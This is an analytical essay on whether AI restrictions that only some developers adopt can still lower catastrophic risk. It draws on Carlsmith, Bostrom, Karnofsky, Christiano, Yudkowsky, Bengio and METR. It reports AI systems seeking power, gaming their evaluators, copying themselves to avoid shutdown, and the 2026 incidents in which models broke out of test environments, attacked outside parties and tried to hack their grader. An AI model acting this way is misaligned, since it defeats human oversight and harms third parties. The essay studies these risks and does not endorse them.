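Suppose, again only for illustration, that one reckless developer has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and nine careful developers have a 1% chance each, all independently. Without restrictions, the total risk is 36%. If only the nine careful developers adopt a perfect restriction, the risk falls to 30%. If only the reckless one adopts it, the risk falls to 9%. The reckless developer's adoption reduces risk far more than that of the other nine combined, so the share of developers that have adopted restrictions is a poor guide to how much risk remains.

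This is a problem for voluntary restrictions, because developers who are already careful seem the most likely to volunteer. A pledge could cover nine-tenths of the developers but only a sixth of the risk. Carlsmith adds that developers who spend less on safety might improve their systems' capabilities faster, so the least cautious developers could increasingly control the most powerful systems. On the other hand, more socially responsible developers may also have more money and talent. If the developer with by far the most capable system restricts it, that could remove most of the danger, at least until others catch up.

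Unequal risk can therefore help or hurt the case for partial adoption. It helps if those promoting the restriction can persuade or legally require the most dangerous developer to adopt it. A government that can regulate only one company might still achieve a lot if that company is the most dangerous one.

### The unilateralist's curse

One reason to expect at least one holdout is that developers will judge the danger differently, even if all of them have good intentions. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse situations in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants the best for all and acts if the action seems beneficial. If the action is harmful, someone will still take it whenever the most optimistic member overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial. Bostrom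 and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It has the same structure as the winner's curse in auctions, except that the members aren't acting out of self-interest.

A clear historical example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. Austin reportedly thought a few could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

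In the mathematical model, each member's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful, each member has a probability *q* of wrongly judging it beneficial, and the errors are independent, then the probability that somebody in a group of *N* acts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With an illustrative *q* of 5%, that probability is 23% in a group of five and 64% in a group of twenty. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the harm is as large as a typical error, and a group of four is enough to make the chance that somebody acts about even.

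This is the formula for partial adoption when nobody restricts, with *q* in place of *p*. Here *q* is the chance that a developer goes ahead, whereas *p* is the chance that going ahead leads to a catastrophe. If twenty developers each have a 5% chance of going ahead, and each one that does has an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 40%. That is lower than the 64% chance that at least one developer goes ahead, because going ahead doesn't always cause a catastrophe.

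One condition for the curse is that somebody can make a large enough mistake. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that nobody acts, however large the group, if the harm is greater than the largest error anyone could make. The curse is therefore strongest for actions that look only slightly bad, and it weakens as the harm becomes more obvious. Estimates of the danger from AI currently vary so widely that this limit offers little reassurance, although clearer evidence could change that.

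The risk also depends on whether the developers' errors are independent. If all twenty used the same evidence in the same way, they would reach the same verdict, so the chance that anyone went ahead would stay at 5%, but if one went ahead, all would. Pooling evidence is better, because the errors in separate estimates tend to cancel out. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that people often still disagree after sharing everything they can easily communicate.

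People can also account for the unilateralist's curse when they decide. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers scientists deciding whether to publish a paper that might be dangerous. Suppose there are fifteen scientists, and each one's private impression of whether the paper is harmful is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression publishes, someone will almost certainly publish a harmful paper. But a scientist's decision matters only if the other fourteen don't publish. If they held back because the paper looks bad to them, that is strong evidence against publishing.

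But if every scientist stayed silent for this reason, no one could infer the others' impressions from their silence, and each scientist could go back to trusting their own. In the stable outcome, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time. By the post's formula, the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper is then about 43%, and it stays near that level as the group grows instead of approaching 100%. A majority vote would have less than a 2% chance of approving a harmful paper.

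Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people often reason this way. The LessWrong post gives a more hopeful view, citing research on federal auctions in which companies did seem to allow for the winner's curse. AI companies might be capable of the same care, but an overconfident bidder loses its own money, while much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on others.

An institution often makes the decision instead. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that societies usually keep the curse under control. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.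 Bostrom and colleagues add that where each country makes its own laws, the most optimistic country is the most likely to allow the action.

Another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects more broadly that acting alone is often good, citing Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and that people already face strong pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had generally deferred to the group. But many of the post's examples involve people whose values differed from those of the authorities, whereas the curse concerns people who share a goal and disagree about the facts. The model also assumes that the action is harmful, so it can't show that building unrestricted AI *is* harmful, only that somebody may well build it if it is. And the curse doesn't explain a developer that knows the danger and goes ahead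 for profit.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block something good. The United Nations Security Council has this problem because each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. An agreement to restrict AI would have it too if it took effect only once every developer signed. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a good agreement to be harmful, it would fail 64% of the time. An agreement that needed fewer signatures would avoid giving each developer a veto, but its members would have to accept that developers who didn't sign would remain unrestricted.

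## Whether one unrestricted deployment is enough for a catastrophe

The benefit of partial restraint depends heavily on *p*, the chance that one unrestricted developer causes a catastrophe. A single AI system could do irreversible harm only if it was capable enough to overcome opposition, had some way to spread or gain resources, and continued until people could no longer stop it. If any of these conditions fails, the system may still cause a serious accident, but the world can recover from it.

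### What a single system would need

Carlsmith writes in a 2021 report that if a deployed system starts seeking power, people may well notice and prevent it from getting that power, which he calls *correction*. In a simple case, a laboratory might notice that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut the system down.

Whether an unrestricted AI system could cause a catastrophe depends on its opponents as well as its own abilities. Even a system that is excellent at hacking will fail if the defences are better, and by the time such systems exist, people will probably have better tools for detecting and containing them, including other AI systems. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still not outperform the best organisations with the best technology. It could try to improve itself, but this takes computing power, data, and trial and error, some of which is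 limited by the speed of real-world experiments. If the system was very expensive to train, a better version may cost even more.

With more computing power, a system could run more copies of itself, and the copies might coordinate better than groups of people do. But other buyers may want the same chips, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. The system could steal money or earn it by selling useful services, and Carlsmith thinks a system might rely heavily on peaceful means. Automated factories and power grids would be much easier for it to control than ones that need human workers, so its prospects depend partly on how much of the economy is already automated. Some projects, such as large-scale manufacturing, would be hard to hide.

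Correction can come too late if the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Removing every copy might mean shutting down the internet, and people might decide that this would do too much harm. They could then end up sharing power with the system. Carlsmith considers that a dire situation, and possibly an unstable one, since the system would still have reasons and opportunities to take more power. A system with long-term objectives might also give people nothing to correct for years, behaving well because openly seeking power was not yet worth the risk, and then change course once other systems had thrown society into disorder.

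An AI system that seeks power could still fail to take control. Carlsmith estimated that if deployed systems sought power in ways that did more than a trillion dollars of damage, there would be a 40% chance of this growing into the permanent disempowerment of humanity. On that estimate, people would probably regain control even after such damage.

### Fast, discontinuous and concentrated take-off

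Many people who think one system would be enough expect AI to improve very suddenly. The usual word for the transition from advanced AI to much more capable and dangerous AI is *take-off*, and Carlsmith separates several claims that people often run together:

- A *fast* take-off happens in a short time.
- A *discontinuous* take-off happens much faster than past trends would have predicted.
- A *concentrated* take-off leaves one developer, group or AI system with far more powerful AI than anyone else.
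- An *intelligence explosion* is a period of explosive growth in which AI speeds up AI research.
- *Recursive self-improvement* means that one particular system repeatedly improves itself.

Progress could be fast but still in line with earlier trends, with no developer far ahead and people still doing most of the research.

A concentrated take-off would give one system the largest advantage over the rest of the world. A fast take-off would leave less time for correction and make small leads more important. For example, if capability doubled every year, a developer three months ahead of its rival would have a system about 1.2 times as capable. If capability doubled every month, the same lead would make the system eight times as capable.

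Carlsmith argues that a catastrophe could happen without any of these extreme scenarios. People would be in a precarious position if nearly all of the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most of the world's scientific and economic growth, even if this came about gradually. Chimpanzees have little say in what happens to them, even though no single human rules the world. Many similarly capable AI systems, sometimes competing and sometimes cooperating, could leave people in the same position.

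This is a good answer to people who dismiss the danger because sudden take-off seems far-fetched. But it describes a world in which most leading systems are misaligned, so it does not show that a single holdout would be enough for a catastrophe. For that, one system would still have to get far ahead of the others or find a way to do great harm without being far ahead.

There is some evidence that progress has sped up. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, agrees with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models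 may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This speedup need not lead to an explosion in AI capabilities because, as Carlsmith points out, such feedback loops can also peter out.

### What warning shots can and cannot do

Weak systems are easier to correct than strong ones and more likely to misbehave where someone will notice. Carlsmith calls their failures *warning shots*, such as early agents lying to people or breaking out of the environments meant to contain them. Researchers can also try to provoke this behaviour in settings they control. If it appears early, they have more time to understand it.

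A bad enough incident could lead to product recalls, new laws, or even a worldwide ban that would have seemed impossible before. Nuclear accidents helped turn the United States away from nuclear power, perhaps too far. Countries have also largely avoided human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. Some people conclude that if AI improves gradually, the world will notice any serious problem long before it becomes catastrophic.

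Carlsmith finds this overoptimistic. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail, so they may give fewer warnings without being safer. Developers could then wrongly conclude that the earlier failures happened because the systems weren't intelligent enough. The period of clumsy, visible attempts might be very short, because a system that understands why power is useful may soon understand how to avoid getting caught.

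Even clear warnings will not stop every developer. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on global warming in the 1980s, yet the problem kept getting worse, partly because so many actors contribute to it. Warning shots may persuade a holdout that doubted the danger, but they will do much less to persuade one that knowingly accepts it for profit or military advantage.

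### One decisive failure or many smaller ones

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that a catastrophe could come from many smaller failures adding up. In that case, the world could tolerate some holdouts, and how many would depend on how much harm it can absorb.

Suppose that each holdout has a 30% chance of a serious failure, independently of the others. The table compares a world in which one such failure causes a catastrophe with a world in which it takes three. The numbers are again illustrative.

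| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Ten holdouts | Five holdouts | Two holdouts | One holdout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 97% | 83% | 51% | 30% |
| Three | 62% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, persuading five of the ten developers to restrict their systems lowers the risk by only 14 percentage points. If a catastrophe takes three failures, persuading the same five lowers the risk by 46 points, and if only two developers held out, both could fail without causing a catastrophe. Near-universal adoption would then be unnecessary, as long as the number of holdouts stayed small.

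However, many small failures could all come from one company. A single holdout might run thousands of copies of a model or sell access to millions of customers, and copies of the same model have the same flaws. The risk therefore depends on how widely people use the holdouts' systems, so one very popular holdout could be more dangerous than five obscure ones.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

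*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers more generally when a few actors are enough to devastate civilisation. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have banned nuclear physics, but the secret would eventually have got out. Among millions of people able to build a bomb, a few hundred would probably have used one, whether out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen. Their combined attacks could have destroyed civilisation even if none of them was capable of doing so alone.

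Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

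The number of actors needed to cause a catastrophe depends on how destructive each one can be. If a team of five took a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If a similar team could make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

These examples involve people who intend to cause destruction, but a developer of misaligned AI need not intend any harm. Bostrom gives a closer example from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations ruled this out, but calculations can be wrong, and a 1954 American test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6. Suppose the scientists had found a 1% chance of ignition and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone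 to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. In this scenario, a few powerful actors have an incentive to take a risk that everyone would bear.

Bostrom also describes two kinds of vulnerability in which a few holdouts matter much less. In one, many actors each do slight damage, as in a far worse version of global warming. In the other, everyone wrongly believes that a technology is safe. Perfect coordination would not help then, because all the developers would agree to go ahead.

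Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. The hypothesis shows that the argument for near-universal adoption could be right about some technology, but that technology may not be AI, so applying the argument to AI requires evidence about AI.

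### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a misaligned system would ever get far enough to cause a catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that a new method does little until companies turn it into products and people change how they work. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their factories first.

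Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They expect buyers to demand that a system prove itself on less important tasks before it gets any real power. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They treat deception as an important engineering problem, but point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to help detect it.

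Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. If the comparison is right, developers' failures would probably be highly correlated, so partial adoption might do little to reduce the risk.

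Kapoor and Narayanan would make society more resilient to dangerous AI instead of trying to stop it from spreading. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that limiting who has dangerous AI delays its spread by a few months at most and relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it. Resilience offers many places to intervene. Someone planning a biological attack still has to get materials, use specialised equipment and learn practical skills, and governments can make each of these harder. If this works well enough, *p* is low whoever builds the system, and the last few holdouts matter little.

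One objection is that AI may not stay normal. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. A more specific objection is that slow adoption holds back customers but not attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the later essay, and say their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Slow adoption also seems not to hold back an AI system that breaks into computers on its own, since it can do harm without any hospital or bank choosing to adopt it.

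The history of computer security gives defenders some hope. Tools that find software flaws at a scale no human can match have been freely available for years and have become a core part of defence. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that during the transition, worms did billions of dollars of damage and teenagers brought down major websites. They expect trouble again, especially for poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids, and admit that governments have done little to prepare.

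The paperclip example also leaves out the systems that worry Carlsmith most. Carlsmith agrees that nobody will knowingly deploy an obviously useless system. But a system that understands what its testers are looking for may pass every test, whatever its objectives, and people will find it hard to resist deploying it because it is useful.

The journalist Derek Thompson writes that Narayanan and Kapoor consider it normal for a technology to go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as happened with American meatpacking and coal mining. This pattern is reassuring only if society can recover from the early accidents.

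### What happened in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but did not know who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days later OpenAI identified the attackers as its own models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and that the models had also reached other outside parties.

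Amodei describes a swarm of agents that, without being asked, attacked targets unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

The incident is clear evidence that one developer's failure can harm an organisation that had no part in it. An AI system with internet access can cause damage far from its developer, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a country with lax safety rules would suffer most of the resulting accidents itself. Limits on who could use the finished product would not have prevented the harm, because the models escaped during testing. However, Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, so the incident does not show that one misaligned system can defeat the rest of the world.

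Other developers and testers have had similar, less severe failures. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Detection can also be slow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that one of the company's four earlier break-ins happened in January but was found only in August, because the company's first search had missed the relevant records. The seven-month delay did not matter much in that case, but a system trying to spread could do a lot in that time.

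Amodei worries that within six to twelve months of September 2026, a more capable swarm, no more misaligned than OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars and would grow as AI improved. Amodei presents this as a personal judgment, in an essay calling for slower development. The first such attack would fall well short of the devastation Bostrom has in mind, since hundreds of billions of dollars is less than 1% of the world's annual output. The botnet's persistence is more worrying, because it would mean people had failed to remove it.

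Existing systems do not seem to have been able to do this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary of it, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the main finding was that the agents could plausibly have started small deployments outside their developers' control, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

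Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reached a similar view of Anthropic's later models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report.

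Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies partly on limited capabilities, since its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation it lists is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. If METR's researchers are right, *p* was low in mid-2026 mostly because the systems could not yet do enough harm. It will rise as developers train more capable systems, unless safeguards and alignment improve fast enough to compensate.

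## Whether restricted systems can defend against an unrestricted one

Better defences could also keep *p* low, whoever built the dangerous system. If careful developers' AI can detect a holdout's system early or make its attacks fail, the world can tolerate some holdouts. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones.

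Restricting a system also makes it a worse defender. Training a model without hacking skills keeps it from breaking into networks, but also from finding the vulnerabilities that defenders need to fix. Restricted systems can therefore defend against an unrestricted one only where defence takes less capability than attack, or where defenders make up the difference with more computing power and legitimate access, such as to the source code of the software they protect.

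How much defensive ability a developer can give up without raising the overall risk of catastrophe depends on how dangerous its own systems are. Suppose five careless developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five careful developers with unrestricted systems could stop half of those catastrophes, but none caused by their own systems. Suppose also that failures are independent and that a restriction makes the careful developers' own systems perfectly safe. The numbers here and in the table are again illustrative.

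| What the careful developers do | Share of careless developers' catastrophes stopped | Total risk if each careful developer's unrestricted system has a 1% chance of catastrophe | Total risk if that chance is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave their systems unrestricted | 50% | 26% | 54% |
| Restrict, losing some defensive ability | 40% | 27% | 27% |
| Restrict, losing all of it | 0% | 41% | 41% |

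If the careful developers' systems are already fairly safe, restricting them has no net benefit once it removes a fifth of their defensive ability. But restriction is worthwhile when those systems are as dangerous as everyone else's, even if it removes all of that ability. A developer deciding which case it is in will be tempted to trust its own systems more than its rivals'.

### Racing through a minefield

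Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, compares AI developers to people racing through a minefield. Each hopes to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast can set off a mine big enough to endanger all the racers. A cautious developer can cause a disaster by deploying a dangerous system, or allow one by waiting while someone less careful deploys theirs. Karnofsky hopes that cautious companies and governments will together have enough power to contain the incautious ones, by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe.

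He imagines a company that could build world-transforming AI within a year and has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. The company spends this time making its systems safe and protecting them from theft. Once it has a powerful system it can trust, it uses that system to patch software, spot attacks and work out how to make even stronger systems safe.

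Deliberately limited systems could help at the start, for example by automating safety research. But Karnofsky also wants the company to keep improving its systems so they stay ahead of those built by less cautious developers. He expects that if cautious developers gave up AI altogether, incautious ones would end up with the more powerful systems. The minefield analogy is therefore a better argument for restricting a system until it is safe than for permanently capping AI's abilities.

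Karnofsky recognises that the plan could fail. Safety methods might stop working as systems improve, or careless developers might invest more and pull ahead. Attack might also be so much easier than defence that dangerous systems would do catastrophic damage even if safe ones had several times their resources. Cautious developers would then have to prevent nearly all dangerous deployments, which would make near-universal adoption necessary.

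In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2025, Karnofsky estimated a roughly 50% chance that things would go well even if humanity remains reckless. An estimate that high would be hard to believe if careless deployments were nearly always fatal.

### Fixing flaws before attackers find them

The best evidence on AI-assisted defence comes from computer security. Under Project Glasswing, the defenders who received Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 use it to look for flaws in critical software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, when Anthropic gave additional vetted security teams access to models with reduced safeguards.

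Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 37,966 findings but marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes. Of the findings, 1,654 were duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

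Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software. It leaves out flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch, so the true number of fixes is probably higher. However, the experts in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also consider fixing flaws the real bottleneck.

Restricted systems are at somewhat less of a disadvantage if people can't keep up with the software flaws that existing models report, because a more capable model would mostly add to the backlog. A fixed flaw also stays fixed, however capable the next attacker is. But a weaker defender may miss the flaws that a stronger attacker would find. If a program has 100 flaws and its maintainers fix 95, an attacker who can find one of the other five may still get in. Defenders therefore need a head start, access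 to the code, and enough people to make and install the fixes.

The type of restriction also matters. Anthropic restricted the model's deployment rather than its capabilities, so defenders still benefited from its hacking skills.

### Detection, medicine and competition

Recognising an attack often takes less skill than carrying one out, so a less capable system might still detect it. Christiano (2022) argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. But researchers usually want others to understand their work, whereas an attacker can hide its actions or make them look ordinary. A weak defender becomes less reliable as the attacker becomes more capable. Defenders also need to see activity across many organisations' networks and have the authority to act, and more intelligent AI would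 not by itself provide either.

Narrow systems may be more useful in medicine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that most scientific investigations concern a single field, so specialised AI might be enough for them, at least for now. Its best-known example is software that predicts how proteins fold. Such a system could help design vaccines without being able to hack computers or persuade people, though some biological capabilities are dangerous in themselves.

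Physical defences depend even less on matching the attacker's intelligence. Good masks and clean indoor air can protect people from an airborne disease that nobody has seen before. The main constraints are money, factories and time. A weaker defender can prepare for many threats in advance, but it is in a much worse position if it starts only after an attack, because masks that arrive after an outbreak do little good.

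Safe systems might also leave a dangerous one with less to exploit. Christiano uses the term "free energy" for opportunities that a misaligned system could use to grow explosively, which might include badly secured computers or easy ways to make money. If many safe systems have already secured the computers and are competing for customers, a newcomer will find it harder to gain power.

This defence conflicts most directly with restriction. Karnofsky expects it to work when the safe systems are widely used and about as powerful as the dangerous one. A safe system provides little competition if only a few vetted customers can use it or if it is far less capable.

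### Using a lead to secure agreement

A developer or country with a lead could try to prevent the dangerous deployment by persuading others to accept limits. Karnofsky suggests offering valuable AI products only to countries that let inspectors check for dangerous projects. Amodei describes a gentler way to influence other companies, in which a leading developer shows that responsible practices are possible. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice.

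Amodei admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. A developer that stops below the frontier loses some of its influence as others pass it. It could keep the lead by building a more capable system and restricting only its deployment, but the dangerous system would then exist.

Rival governments may also see the lead as a threat and respond with sanctions or sabotage instead of negotiating. Christiano warns that an AI company with overwhelming military power could dictate a new world order, and that states would rightly see this as a threat to their existence. Whoever holds the lead therefore seems more likely to secure an agreement by offering benefits than by threatening force.

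### Whether safe systems are too weak to help

Yudkowsky uses the term *pivotal act* for a single action large enough to prevent anyone else from building a misaligned system that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful a system would need to be. He believes that no system could be both strong enough to stop every other developer and weak enough to be safe.

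Yudkowsky argues that people can't perform a pivotal act now, so an AI that performed one would have to do things they couldn't work out for themselves. Those abilities would carry over to other tasks, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He concludes that any system able to perform a pivotal act would also be able to kill everyone, and that there are therefore no "pivotal weak acts".

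Christiano replies that no single act has to be pivotal. Safe systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by convincingly demonstrating the risk, and by taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise use to grow explosively. He expects AI to become useful for such work well before it is catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up safety research.

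Gradual progress doesn't settle this dispute, because dangerous abilities could still arrive before sufficiently useful ones. Glasswing is some evidence for Christiano's view, since its models helped defenders while METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models to be low. But finding software flaws is far easier than protecting the world from a superintelligence. A developer might also struggle to stop at the right level of capability. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* notes that plans to build up defences with AI depend on being able to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people.

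Yudkowsky's demand for a pivotal act is most convincing if one unrestricted superintelligence would be unstoppable, because then the only defence is to prevent anyone from building it. If defenders could defeat a holdout's first dangerous system, they would not need to control every other developer. Christiano's proposal to demonstrate the risk also depends partly on wider adoption, because a demonstration helps by persuading other developers or governments to be more careful.

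### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues attribute an AI agent's power to its intelligence, its pursuit of goals and its means of acting on the world. To make a powerful system safe, they propose a *Scientist AI* that would keep the intelligence but have no goals of its own and little means of acting. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system would learn to distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that it could learn from people's writing without imitating their motives.

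Scientist AI could then act as a *guardrail* for other systems. When an AI agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability was too high. The guardrail could be less capable than the agent at carrying out actions, because predicting harm doesn't require that ability, but it would still have to understand what the action would lead to. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed on whether this could guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals.

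In July 2026 LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, published a formal argument for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The predictor's training would never reward it for the real-world consequences of its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that causing serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, which the training would discourage. Under the stated assumptions, the chance of accidentally training a dangerous predictor is extremely small. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the predictor.

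If the design works at large scale, it would weaken Yudkowsky's claim that a system without the right objectives must be weak to be safe. But a guardrail protects the world only from the systems it is attached to. In the earlier formula, it lowers *r*, the share of risk left after a developer adopts restrictions, but does little directly to lower a holdout's *p*. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. A malicious user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each step.

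Cost is another obstacle. At the time of the interview with Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier-scale version of its system would cost billions. Critics worry that the system will arrive too late. Bengio thinks the approach might produce more capable systems than current methods do, and he is working on a version that can act as an agent. These advances might make holdouts more willing to adopt the approach, but the agent would need a separate safety argument.

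Bengio and colleagues also accept that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. They are more hopeful than Yudkowsky that research can find a safe way to build such an agent, but they don't expect the non-agentic version to be a complete defence. They argue that global coordination is the only solution to the race between developers, and hope it will be easier if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits.

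## How many developers can build a dangerous system

Persuading developers to restrict their systems is hard when there are ten of them and may be impossible when there are a thousand. As of late 2026, about ten developers of general-purpose AI are within a year of the frontier, all in the United States or China. The group tends to grow because a given level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year, and it can grow suddenly if one developer publishes its model.

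### What a frontier system takes

The largest expense is computing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

Training a model on this scale takes more than money. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out that it is a sophisticated engineering problem. A developer has to split the work across a great many chips without leaving them idle, and few people know how to do that. Developers also need data. Pilz and colleagues did not think a lack of data was limiting general models in 2023, but they cited a forecast that high-quality text could run out by 2026. Developers need good training methods too, and the leading developers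 increasingly keep theirs secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023.

A narrow system can be dangerous and take much less computing to build than a general-purpose model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Far more than ten developers could probably build such a tool. The counts below cover only general-purpose models, which are the main concern for misaligned power-seeking.

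### The developers within a year of the frontier

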